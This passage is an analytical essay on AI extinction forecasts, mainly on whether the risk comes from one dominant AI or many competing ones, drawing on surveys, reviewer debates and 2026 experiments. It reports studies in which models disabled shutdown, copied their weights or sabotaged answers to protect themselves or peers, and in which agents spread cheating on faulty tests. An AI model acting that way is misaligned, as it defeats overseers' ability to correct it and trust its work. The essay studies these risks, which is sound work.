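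## How estimators divide the risk between one AI and many

Most published estimates give only a single total, so readers have to guess how much of it depends on one AI beating all the others. In 2024, Andrew Critch, who wrote the production web story with Russell, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by about 2050 at 85%. He attributed 35 percentage points of that to losing control of an early system, and 50 to a slower process in which many AIs replace people throughout the economy.

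### Critch's two figures

Both figures concern what happens after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work. Critch gave an 80% chance that AGI would be built before the end of 2029.

The 35% is Critch's estimate of the chance that humanity loses control of one of the first few AGI systems and goes extinct as a result. He placed 28 of the 35 percentage points before 2030, meaning that extinction would be unavoidable by then and everyone would be dead before 2040.

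The 50% covers futures in which people get through that period. Automated industries then start to keep one another running without people, as in the production web story. Industries that serve humans but not machines, such as health care, farming and education, decline, and eventually pollution, resource depletion or war kills whoever is left. Critch placed 40 of these 50 percentage points between 2030 and 2040, with the last deaths in the following decade.

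The AIs in this second route could be perfectly obedient to the people who go along with the process. Critch expects between 1% and 10% of people to do so, some because it makes them powerful for a while and others because they think machines should succeed humanity. Much of his 50% may therefore fall outside Carlsmith's estimate, which covers only catastrophes in which AI seeks power in ways nobody intended.

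There is little evidence that enough people would go along with this. After talking to hundreds of colleagues, Critch had the impression that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, would accept human extinction in the service of other goals. A commenter replied that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose extinction. On this view, the hard part would be agreeing that extinction was coming and on which policies would stop it. AI might help people do both, and a gradual process would give them years to use it.

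### Why he could add them

Critch explained in the comments that he had not counted any future twice. If humanity loses control of an early AGI and then dies out because the economy no longer needs people, he counts that future in the 35%, since nobody could have prevented the extinction once control was gone. The 50% covers only futures without an early loss of control. He had hoped the word "additional" before the 50% would make this clear, since "one does not generally add probabilities unless the underlying events are disjoint".

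This is the first-event rule, and it means that the 50% is a share of all futures, including those in which humanity is already doomed by 2030. Of every 100 futures, 35 end through early loss of control. Gradual replacement then ends 50 of the other 65, so the chance of extinction for a humanity that avoids the first danger is

50 / 65 ≈ 0.77

or 77%. It would be easy to take the 50% itself for this conditional probability, particularly as Critch introduces the second route as what happens "assuming we survive that transition". On that reading the total would be much lower:

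0.35 + 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.675

or 67.5%. Critch's own figure for survival rules this out. He gave humanity a 15% chance, which is what remains after subtracting both 35% and 50%, whereas the conditional reading would leave 32.5%.

The 77% estimate is a stronger claim than the 50% figure suggests. Anyone who accepts it must think that even if humanity had kept control of its first AGIs, it would still be more than three times as likely to die out as to survive.

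Critch's division also does not quite match the line between one AI and many. His first route begins with a single system escaping control, but he does not say that the system must beat every rival. In his "flash economy" scenario, several AIs become superintelligent within a few months and agree to divide the world among themselves. That could be an early loss of control with no dominant AI, so the 35% is only an approximate figure for the single-system route.

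Both figures are also for extinction only. The remaining 15% could include futures in which people survive without any influence, so Critch's probability of disempowerment, if he had given one, could have been higher than 85%.

### Would the first route make the second redundant?

Another commenter doubted that humanity would last long enough for the second route, the slow growth of a machine economy, to destroy it. The commenter argued that a runaway AI could kill everyone within a decade only if technology were extremely destructive and hard to defend against. If such technology exists, people whose AIs obey them could also use it to kill everyone, deliberately or by accident.

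Critch agrees about the short term. If everyone is dead by 2035, he thinks early loss of control is the most likely reason. But his total also includes extinctions that finish as late as 2050, which leaves time for a slower process.

This answers the worry about timing, but not the commenter's suggestion that people might cause a quick catastrophe with AI they control. Such a catastrophe fits neither of Critch's routes as he describes them. If it killed everyone in ten of the 65 futures that escape early loss of control, before gradual replacement had got far, 55 futures would remain. If 77% of those still ended through gradual replacement, that route would account for about 42 of the original 100 futures instead of 50, and the total would be 35 + 10 + 42 = 87%. A reader who finds the objection convincing therefore has reason to lower the multipolar figure, but little reason to lower the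 total.

### Preventing one of two competing risks

Doctors face a similar problem when they study causes of death. Someone who dies of a heart attack at 60 cannot die of cancer at 75, so a cure for heart disease would increase the number of people who die of cancer, even though cancer would be no more dangerous.

Critch's two routes are competing risks too, and his 50% is the chance that gradual replacement will end humanity before anything else does. Imagine that some new safety method prevented every early loss of control. The total would fall from 85% to 50% only if all 35 of the rescued futures then turned out well. But they would still have to get through gradual replacement. If they faced the same 77% risk as the others, about 27 of the 35 would end in extinction anyway, for a total of

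0.50 + 0.35 × 0.77 ≈ 0.77

or 77%. Eliminating a route that accounts for 35 percentage points would reduce the total by only eight. Eliminating gradual replacement would reduce it by nearly the full 50, because most of the early danger would already have passed in the futures it saved.

The 77% for rescued futures is an assumption. Nothing in Critch's figures says how dangerous those futures would be afterwards, and the total depends on it:

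| Chance that gradual replacement ends a rescued future | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 40% | 64% |
| 77% | 77% |
| 100% | 85% |

A lower chance of catastrophe by the second route would make sense if governments were what prevented early loss of control. Critch's main hope for preventing that loss is regulation that permits most uses of AI but strictly forbids fully automated AI research. His main hope for avoiding the second route is worldwide coordination to protect industries that serve people. Governments that could enforce such regulation would probably be better than average at this coordination.

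A purely technical fix, however, might rescue futures that are more exposed to gradual replacement than the rest. Humanity may be most likely to lose control of early AGI in futures where companies race hardest and governments are weakest, and a fix that only kept the AIs obedient would leave the racing and the weak governments in place.

### Researchers' views in 2020

The best attempt to get a breakdown like Critch's from a group rather than one person is older. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote in August 2020 to 135 researchers at leading AI safety and governance organisations, along with some independent researchers, and 75 replied. Respondents had to assume that AI had led to an existential catastrophe and estimate how likely it was that each of five scenarios had been the one that occurred.

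| Scenario | Description in the survey, shortened |
|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One AI with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of complete world domination and leaves a future with very little that people value |
| "What failure looks like", part 2 | Several AIs, accidentally trained to seek influence, fail catastrophically and leave humans extinct or without any influence |
| "What failure looks like", part 1 | AIs pursue easily measured goals and humans permanently lose some influence, without either scenario above |
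| War | Developments in AI contribute to a war between humans that causes the catastrophe |
| Misuse | People cause the catastrophe by deliberately misusing AI, other than in such a war |

The median answers for these scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%. The highest median, 20%, went to a sixth option, "other scenarios". (These do not add up to 100% because the median respondent for one scenario need not be the median respondent for the next.)

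On average, respondents gave 16% to the scenario with one dominant AI, 16% to the one with influence-seeking AIs and 18% to the one with easily measured goals. The last two, Christiano's multipolar stories, total 34%, about twice the share of the single-AI scenario that had dominated earlier writing on the subject.

But few of the researchers held a view close to this average. For each scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more. The middle half of the answers for the single-AI scenario ran from 5% to 20%. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, where 0 meant that they had answered at random.

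The wording probably also made the single-system share too small. The first scenario requires an AI that "quickly" becomes capable of domination, but one AI could also become capable of it slowly. For example, if AI made research so fast that one year's lead was worth as much as a century's lead is today, a project could dominate the world without any sudden jump in its abilities. A respondent who feared this most would have had to choose "other scenarios". Some of the descriptions respondents wrote in for that option were variations on the first three scenarios.

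The definition of a catastrophe was also very broad, covering any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently. Taken literally, this includes a nuclear war in 2050 that a safe AGI would have prevented if anyone had built one. One respondent later recalled being unsure whether to count such cases. Anyone who did count them would have given a smaller share to every kind of AI takeover.

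Clarke and colleagues advised readers to treat the survey's results with caution. They acknowledged several weaknesses and singled out the question of whether the scenarios excluded one another. The wording settles some overlaps, such as a future with both easily measured goals and a hostile superintelligence, which belongs to the superintelligence scenario. But it gives no rule for a future in which influence-seeking AIs compete until one of them dominates the world, or one in which a hostile AI provokes a war between countries and then takes over. Two researchers who expected the same future could therefore have put it under different scenarios.

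### Shares of a catastrophe say nothing about its probability

In the same survey, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their probability for the single-AI scenario since their first year in the field. This doesn't show whether their estimates of the total risk rose, fell or stayed the same, because respondents estimated only how likely each scenario would be if a catastrophe happened.

Take a researcher who once gave a 10% chance to AI catastrophe and attributed four-fifths of it to a single dominant AI. Years later, the same researcher attributes only two-fifths to a single AI. At least three changes of mind could explain this (the figures are made up):

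| | Single dominant AI | Everything else | Total | Single-AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original view | 8% | 2% | 10% | 80% |
| Other routes now look more dangerous | 8% | 12% | 20% | 40% |
| Risk has moved from one route to others | 4% | 6% | 10% | 40% |
| A single dominant AI now looks less likely | 1.3% | 2% | 3.3% | 40% |

The total doubles in the first of these changes and falls by two-thirds in the last, but all three would produce the same answer in a survey like this one. To tell them apart, Clarke and colleagues would also have needed each person's total at the time of the survey and in that person's first year.

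Competing risks are another possible explanation. Clarke and colleagues point out that respondents may have found fast takeoff as plausible as ever but come to expect other scenarios to happen first. A researcher could then have lowered their estimate for a single dominant AI without becoming any less worried about what such an AI would do.

### Totals that have risen without a breakdown

Newer surveys, by contrast, report total risk but don't divide it between one AI and many. According to Globaia's *How It Could Go*, an overview of forecasts, the median AI researcher's estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment doubled to 10% between surveys in 2023 and 2024. The two medians don't show whether researchers became more worried about a single dominant AI, started counting routes they had previously ignored, or saw AI improve faster than they expected.

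In February 2026, organisers surveyed people invited to that year's Summit on Existential Security, a gathering of leaders in AI safety and related fields. The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a median probability of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The middle half of their answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

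The question did not mention AI, despite the audience. One respondent thought that complete extinction would be fairly hard to cause, and that most of the danger came from the wider effects of new technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment meant. One would not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no humans as they are today still existed. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, and thought this might not make the future bad.

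The outcome being estimated can matter as much as the route to it. A commenter on the results gave AI takeover about a 35% chance within ten years and mostly agreed with another researcher's estimate that around a quarter of takeovers would lead to extinction. Multiplying the two gives about a 9% chance of extinction. Critch's 85% is also an estimate of extinction, so it is comparable to the 9% rather than the 35%, and the two people disagree more than their headline figures suggest.

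Combining the 2026 total with the 2020 shares would also be a mistake, because the shares come from mostly different people, who answered six years earlier about a broader set of catastrophes that all involved AI in some way. Multiplying the 25% total by the 16% and 34% shares gives 4% for a single dominant AI and 8.5% for Christiano's two stories, but these figures would not reliably fill in the breakdown that both surveys lack.

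The summit survey asked which dangers deserved more resources. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more effort put into preventing people from using AI to seize power, while opinion leaned slightly towards putting less into preventing takeover by misaligned AI. These answers reflect how neglected respondents thought each danger was as well as how serious, so a respondent could think misaligned AI the greater threat and still want additional resources to go elsewhere. The categories also don't distinguish between one AI and many.

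One critic also argued that the organisers had partly selected for guests with a particular outlook, and had given them widely read memos urging more attention to human takeover. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had decided which memos were most prominent, and that many attendees had probably answered before reading them. Either way, people who attend a summit on existential risk have usually already decided that the risk is serious, so their median is a poor guide to what AI researchers in general think. Globaia's figure for AI researchers in general is well under half as high.

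### Other recent figures

No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked people to divide AI risk between one dominant system and many. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) is the closest in form, dividing global catastrophes into those that AI directly causes and all others. It defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, so a catastrophe need not be existential.

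If AI progresses rapidly up to 2030, the median expert gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause. If progress is slow, the median for AI is 2%. AI's share of the total risk is about two-thirds in the rapid case and 30% in the slow one. Unlike the 2020 survey, this one reports probabilities as well as shares, so it shows that AI's share is larger in the rapid case at least partly because experts think an AI catastrophe is more likely.

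These experts also had trouble assigning catastrophes to causes. Some attributed a large share of the risk to AI because they thought it was becoming so involved in every kind of catastrophe that it was hard to imagine one without AI. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate risks.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models for the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment and got a median of 10%. In 88% of answers, the main cause was loss of control over AI, and in 10% it was competitive pressures. The models were probably repeating what people had written.

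A few individuals have given rough splits in online discussions. One put the chance of something like gradual disempowerment at around 40%, compared with about 10% for a direct takeover by AI that had hidden its aims, after allowing for safety measures. The 40% also includes extreme concentration of power and the loss of democracy. Some of those futures do not belong to the multipolar route, because a small group of people would rule with the help of AI and humanity as a whole would not have lost its influence. Another person, whose total estimate was roughly 20% to 30%, expected developers to align individual systems well enough to prevent any one of them from taking over, and thought most of the remaining risk came from complex systems of many AIs and an economy that no longer depended on people.

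Both agree with Critch that many AIs are the larger danger. Their agreement is weak support for his figures, since people who join discussions of this subject are likely to find the multipolar route more plausible than most people do. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, one respondent named the focus on rogue AI as the top misconception about catastrophic risk, and pointed instead to harms that build up slowly, such as growing inequality and the effects of fake news. But a single answer to an optional question is weak evidence of how common the view is.

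Other prominent researchers have not separated the routes. In an essay published by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), one of the researchers behind the work on gradual disempowerment wrote that complete disempowerment and extinction could be more likely than not. That estimate covers both a sudden event involving rogue AI and a gradual process.

It is similarly unclear whether Christiano's recent warning is about one AI or many. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer in relatively gradual takeoff, and reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He has changed his view of how soon this could happen, but that doesn't show whether he now expects one AI to take over, since his own story of influence-seeking systems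 also ends with a sudden loss of control to many of them.

Better data would need a clear rule for overlaps as well as separate figures. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, which asks people for the mildest scenario they would still call doom, tells them to count gradual disempowerment followed by extinction as extinction. This assigns each such future to one outcome but hides the route, because a quick takeover that killed everyone would also count as extinction. Herrington (2026) described a tool in *We made a map of the doom debate* that keeps the routes visible. It arranges the possible threats in a tree, lets users enter their own probability for each path, and calculates how much their overall view depends on each assumption.

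## Whether rival AIs make catastrophe less likely

None of these surveys asked for the probability of catastrophe if no AI ever dominates the world. A forecaster who drops the single-AI assumption has to estimate it afresh, because rival AIs might protect people by exposing or fighting a dangerous AI, but they might also be dangerous themselves.

In the earlier example, a forecaster gave 30% to dominance by one AI and 50% to catastrophe if that happened. The total is then 15% plus seven-tenths of the missing number:

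| Chance of catastrophe without a dominant AI | Total |
|---|---|
| 10% | 22% |
| 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 64% |

Stopping one AI from dominating lowers the total probability of catastrophe if the chance of catastrophe without a dominant AI is below 50%, and raises it if that chance is above 50%.

### The case that rivals protect people

Reviewing Carlsmith's draft in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner (2021) argued that a dangerous AI would appear in a world already full of other capable AIs, including narrow systems for cyber defence. He said that powerful agents with bad or selfish aims already exist, and that competition usually keeps them in check. His examples are Amazon and China, which he describes as having the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military. He added that an AI also needs computing power, so a navy could stop its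 chip shipments and missiles could destroy its data centres.

He thought that for AIs to disempower everyone in such a world, many different systems would have to go wrong in the same way and deceive people together from the start. American and Chinese military AIs would have to do this despite orders to fight each other.

Aschenbrenner gave a 20% chance that power-seeking AI would go on to disempower humanity if it had already caused over $1 trillion of damage. Carlsmith gave 40%. Both figures include futures in which one AI gets far ahead, so neither estimates the risk when none does. Aschenbrenner's argument does not apply to futures in which one AI gets far ahead. He wrote that "we are doomed" if someone in a garage could suddenly build a very advanced AI in a world like today's.

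Suppose both men gave a 10% chance to one AI getting far ahead at this stage, and thought disempowerment certain if it did. That would account for 100 cases of disempowerment in 1,000 futures. Aschenbrenner's 20% leaves 100 more cases among the other 900 futures, or 11%, while Carlsmith's 40% leaves 300, or 33%. Their published estimates differ by a factor of two, but their estimates for futures with rival AIs would differ by a factor of three.

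Some of the disagreement may come from what each estimate counts rather than from views about rival AIs. Aschenbrenner's 20% mostly covers catastrophic disempowerment and leaves out cases in which AIs with nearly the right goals take over. Carlsmith's 40% includes those cases.

Carlsmith replied that AIs can hold one another in check without helping humans, just as competition among humans does not help chimpanzees. He imagined a world where several evenly matched AIs each try to maximise clicks on a different website, and people cannot compete with any of them. In his view, rivalry among AIs protects people only if people can compete too. They could do so with aligned AIs (ones that do not seek power in unintended ways) that are as capable as the misaligned ones, or with other advantages, such as narrower AI tools, control of chips and existing armies. He expected these other advantages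 to help only temporarily at best if AI kept improving.

He also doubted that people could simply tell one misaligned AI to fight another. They would still need to stop their AI from seizing power, and if they wanted it to win, they would be tempted to give it more resources and freedom. But he did not expect all AIs to unite against humanity. In a slower takeoff, he expected people and moderately powerful misaligned AIs to trade and bargain in complicated ways, which he found somewhat reassuring.

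Levinstein, another reviewer, wanted Carlsmith to pay more attention to the balance of power between aligned and misaligned AIs. That balance could favour either side. Levinstein put the probability of disempowerment at 50%, higher than Carlsmith's estimate.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, argue that even a minority of aligned AIs would help, using a thought experiment in which each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one AI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of an aligned ruler. If a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth of them will be aligned, so humanity will almost certainly have some powerful allies. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer the second outcome because a minority can have influence as part of a coalition, as small countries often do. They accept that AIs might instead fight long wars in which humanity is a civilian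 casualty. They say that if such wars were likely enough, gambling once on a single AI might be safer.

Allies can help only if they survive, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also model whether a second AI can defend itself before the first one attacks. The first AI wins if preparing its attack takes less time than its rival's lag plus the time the rival needs to prepare a defence. A rival that is 15 days behind and needs three days to prepare is safe after 18 days, which is soon enough if the attack takes 30 days to prepare but too late if it takes six. This part of their argument affects the probability that one AI dominates, but not the estimate of how dangerous the world is if none does.

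Wu's student dissertation on the same question, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), compares one dominant AI with many competing ones in three cases. Wu judges competition better for humans in all three. If the AIs are benevolent, one might misunderstand its task, for instance by drugging people to make them happy, and the others could stop it. If only some AIs are on humanity's side, people can join forces with those. If none are, one AI might stop a rival from exterminating humans because it expects the rival to gain more from their extinction, or the AIs might be too busy fighting each other to try. Wu concedes that competition could still end badly for people.

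Only the last of these arguments works without any helpful AIs, and it mainly concerns extinction. In Wu's worst case, the AIs have already enslaved humanity, and rivalry between them might keep people alive. That rivalry would prevent permanent disempowerment only if people later regained some power, which Wu considers possible.

### The case that rivals add to the danger

More developers means more chances for something to go wrong. Carlsmith argued that as more groups become able to build powerful AI, they will vary more in how cautious they are. Even if most are careful, one might overestimate how safe its system is, or care more about profit than about the risk to everyone else.

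Lifland thought Carlsmith's way of dividing up the question led people to underestimate this problem, because it encourages them to ask how likely a particular AI, or set of AIs, is to disempower humanity. Lifland would instead ask how likely the world is to reach a state in which nobody deploys an AI that could. Stopping one dangerous AI is not enough if another developer can release one a year later. Carlsmith agreed that reaching such a state was important, but thought estimating the chance of a good future in general would bring in too many other risks, such as people misusing aligned AI.

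Competition may also make each developer less careful. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), some people who fear extinction from AI expect rivalry between superpowers to increase the risk of losing control, because it encourages developers to cut corners on safety. Safety work takes time that could be spent making a system more capable, so a developer that would otherwise be careful may take risks to keep up. Its rivals may then take more risks.

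Carlsmith pointed out that competition does not lower safety standards in every industry. Drug companies gain a great deal by being first to market, yet regulation and legal liability have kept their safety standards fairly high. Aschenbrenner thought society was, if anything, too cautious about new technology. In 2020, no country infected volunteers to test Covid vaccines, though doing so might have produced a vaccine six months earlier and given that country a huge advantage over others. Carlsmith agreed that such caution was somewhat encouraging, but cited gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter viruses in ways that can make them more dangerous, as a counterexample.

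Racing between developers mostly affects an earlier step in the calculation by making alignment more likely to fail, which also raises the risk that a single AI takes over. A forecaster who has already raised the chance that alignment fails because of racing should not also raise the chance of disempowerment for the same reason.

Misaligned AIs might also protect each other. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, every model tested, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, protected itself or another model without being given that goal. Their methods included introducing errors into their answers, disabling shutdown processes and copying out model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. This is a reason not to count on one AI to report or shut down another, though protecting another model in a test is very different from joining it in a takeover.

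The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real incident in which bad behaviour seems to have spread among a group of AI agents through a message board. So far there is no evidence that any of the agents tried to report or stop the others. But they probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been unusually easy to influence.

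Carlsmith notes in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* that humans could also lose control to AIs that never cooperate with each other. Even *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, which treats the dangers of a single dominant power as underexplored, lists some lasting problems of a world with many AIs. Any of the AIs might attempt a takeover at any time, and society could get stuck in bad arrangements that nobody can change alone.

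Carlsmith's reviewers did not agree on how likely disempowerment would be if his earlier conditions held. Eleven of them gave a separate figure:

| Probability of disempowerment | Reviewer |
|---|---|
| Far below 1% | An anonymous reviewer |
| 0.5% | Thorstad |
| 20% | Aschenbrenner |
| 30% | Garfinkel |
| 50% | Levinstein, Tarsney |
| 64% | Nanda |
| 75% | Wallace |
| 80% | Lifland |
| 90% | Another anonymous reviewer |
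| 95% | Kokotajlo |

The median is 50%, a little above Carlsmith's own 40%. But many of the reviewers' reasons had little to do with rivalry. Kokotajlo, for example, expected civilisation to respond badly to warnings, and Thorstad doubted that disempowerment would be permanent. The table therefore shows how uncertain the condition is, but not how much of that uncertainty comes from disagreement about rival AIs.

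### Whether AIs would fail together

Both cases depend on whether different developers' AIs tend to fail together. Suppose that five developers each build a powerful AI, and that each AI has a 10% chance of being misaligned. If the five outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one AI is misaligned is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

or 41%. If the outcomes are fully correlated, either all five AIs are misaligned or none are, and the chance is only 10%.

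| | Independent | Fully correlated |
|---|---|---|
| At least one AI is misaligned | 41% | 10% |
| One or two are misaligned, and the rest are aligned | 40% | 0% |
| Three or more are misaligned | 0.9% | 10% |
| All five are misaligned | 0.001% | 10% |

If the AIs' failures are fully correlated, about three-quarters fewer futures contain a misaligned AI than if the failures are independent, but in those futures no aligned AI is left to help. With independent failures, misaligned AIs are nearly always outnumbered by aligned ones.

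Whether independent or fully correlated failures are worse depends on how well aligned AIs can contain misaligned ones. If catastrophe has an 80% chance whenever most or all of the AIs are misaligned, and an aligned majority prevents it 90% of the time, the risk is about 4.7% with independent failures and 8% with full correlation. If an aligned majority prevents catastrophe only 70% of the time, the risk with independent failures rises to 12.7%, while the risk with full correlation stays at 8%. The two risks are equal when an aligned majority prevents catastrophe about 82% of the time.

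The 41% figure assumes that AIs fail independently, and in almost all of the futures it covers, most of the AIs are aligned. A pessimist who uses it therefore can't usually also assume that no aligned AIs will be around to help. The 10% figure assumes that if any AI is misaligned, all of them are, so an optimist who uses it can't also hope for help from aligned rivals.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's thought experiment has the same limitation. About a tenth of a large population of AIs will be aligned only if the outcomes are mostly independent. If every developer uses the same alignment method, and that method has a 10% chance of working, there is a 90% chance that the population contains no aligned AIs. Humanity would then be no more likely to have an aligned AI than if a single AI ruled the world.

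Aschenbrenner considered whether failures would be correlated a central question, and thought it implausible that they would be across so many different kinds of AI. Carlsmith thought correlated failure quite likely, because all developers would be relying on the world's knowledge of alignment at the time. If nobody knew how to align powerful AIs, everyone who built them would build misaligned ones. He added that this could happen without the AIs planning anything together.

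He also described an intermediate case, in which developers can align their AIs only by making them weaker or more expensive to run. People would then have aligned AIs on their side, but misaligned AIs would outcompete those. A forecaster therefore has to consider how capable the aligned AIs would be as well as how many there were. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, the first post of a planned series that Beren (2026) calls highly speculative, human survival in a world of many AIs also depends on how far alignment succeeds.

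### Games with two and three players

Two experiments from 2026 tested how AI systems behave towards one another. The first, *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), had language models play a simple war game. In each round, every player chose to attack or do nothing, and the game ended as soon as anyone attacked. A player did best by attacking while the others did nothing, second best if nobody attacked, third best if both sides attacked, and worst by doing nothing while someone else attacked. Games lasted at most ten rounds, but players usually did not know this.

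Four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each played 20 games of each version, for a total of 320:

| Version | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two players | 65% |
| Three players | 81.3% |
| Two players who could send each other messages | 42.5% |
| Two players who knew there would be ten rounds | 100% |

A third player adds another chance of an attack, much as a sixth developer would add another chance of failure, and the players also became more aggressive. In the basic two-player games, 79 of 160 players (49%) attacked, compared with 149 of 240 (62%) in the three-player games. Anthropic's Sonnet model never attacked in the basic two-player games, but 30% of its three-player games ended in an attack.

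This is some evidence that long conflicts between AIs are a danger, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge. It is weak evidence about human disempowerment, because the game includes no humans. A war between AIs might kill people, or it might weaken an AI that would otherwise have threatened them. The game also has no version with a single dominant AI, so we can't tell from the results whether many AIs are more dangerous than one.

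Chupilkin cautions against applying the results directly to the behaviour of states, and the rules of the game made a surprise attack the most rewarding move. Real rivals might have more to lose from war and more to gain from trade, and they could also talk to each other. Allowing messages reduced attacks more than adding a third player increased them, but only the two-player games allowed messages, so it is unclear whether they would work as well with three players.

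### Cheating that spreads between agents

The second study bears more directly on correlation. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so correct code would always fail it. Their instructions forbade writing code designed only to pass the tests. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail that test, or report that the test was faulty.

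In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Agents in teams could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

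Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one persistent cheater in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

If power-seeking spread between AIs in this way, failures could begin independently and end up correlated. In the example with five developers, at least one AI would be misaligned in 41% of futures. If misaligned AIs always corrupted the others, no aligned rival would remain in any of those futures. With the same 80% chance of catastrophe when all the AIs are misaligned, the risk of catastrophe would be 33%, compared with 8% if the AIs shared the same flaws from the start.

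But the experiments are a long way from showing that this would happen. Cheating on a programming test is much less serious than seizing power, and a teammate's cheat also showed agents how to pass a test that honest code could not pass. The agents were teammates, and in most of the experiments they were all copies of one OpenAI model. AIs from competing companies might share less of their work and have different weaknesses. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a teammate's cheat accepted.

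The habit did not always last, either. When agents started a second problem in the same conversation, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

Honest agents could also limit the spread, especially if they spoke up early. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one teammate do so. One warning reduced this to 12, and two warnings to 2. In another, 20% cheated after a warning if the record did not say whether the cheat had succeeded, compared with 82% if the system had already accepted it. Aligned AIs might therefore be much better at stopping a bad practice from spreading than at reversing it once it is established. These results give forecasters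 reason to doubt that failures would be independent, but also reason not to assume that one misaligned AI would corrupt all the rest. Forecasters would also need to know how often aligned AIs could contain one that was actively trying to take power, which these experiments don't measure.

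## Whether listing more routes inflates the estimate

In March 2026, Soares gave a talk at Harvard on the case that advanced AI could kill everyone, followed by a discussion that included counterarguments. Before and after the event, 89 audience members estimated the probability of human extinction or similar disempowerment if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band in about an hour (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*).

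The risk stayed practically the same during the evening, so only people's judgement of it changed. They may have heard a good argument for the first time or felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. Newcomers' estimates changed the most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs.

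A forecaster could also have a good or bad reason for raising their total estimate after reading about the multipolar route. They may have overlooked a real danger before, or a detailed story may have made a danger they had already counted easier to imagine.

### Why a longer list can raise the total

In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. An event usually seems more probable when its description lists the ways it could happen, which is called the unpacking effect.

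In one study, Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford undergraduates about a person picked at random from everyone who had died in the United States the previous year. Some students estimated the chance that the person had died of natural causes. Others gave separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, which averaged 22%, 18% and 33%. The researchers did the same with unnatural causes, which they divided into accidents, homicide and others.

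| | Judged as one category | Sum of three separate judgements | Actual share of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural causes | 58% | 73% | 92% |
| Unnatural causes | 32% | 53% | 8% |

Unpacking raised the estimates for both natural and unnatural causes, which made the first more accurate and the second less accurate. So if a forecaster's total rises when someone asks about three routes instead of "AI catastrophe", the rise doesn't show which total is better.

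In Tversky and Koehler's theory, each description has a level of support, s, which is roughly how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Listing the components of a hypothesis tends to increase its support. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster's support is 1 for "AI catastrophe" and 9 for "no AI catastrophe". The probability of catastrophe is then 1 / 10, or 10%. If the forecaster thinks separately about one dominant AI, many AIs and chokepoints, and support for catastrophe rises to 1.6, the probability becomes 1.6 / 10.6, or about 15%. If the forecaster also lists ways humanity could survive, such as the four that Cappelen and colleagues describe, support for "no AI catastrophe" might rise from 9 to 12. The probability of catastrophe then falls to 1.6 / 13.6, or about 12%.

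Someone who lists only routes to catastrophe will therefore tend to give a higher probability of catastrophe than someone with the same evidence who lists only ways to survive. Listing both before estimating is an easy precaution, though the two distortions may not cancel out.

Listing examples can also lower an estimate. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found in *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking* (2004) that people thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" less likely than death from "disease". The examples probably drew attention away from heart disease and cancer. A list of AI catastrophes that begins with far-fetched cases could have the same effect.

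### What people miss when the list is short

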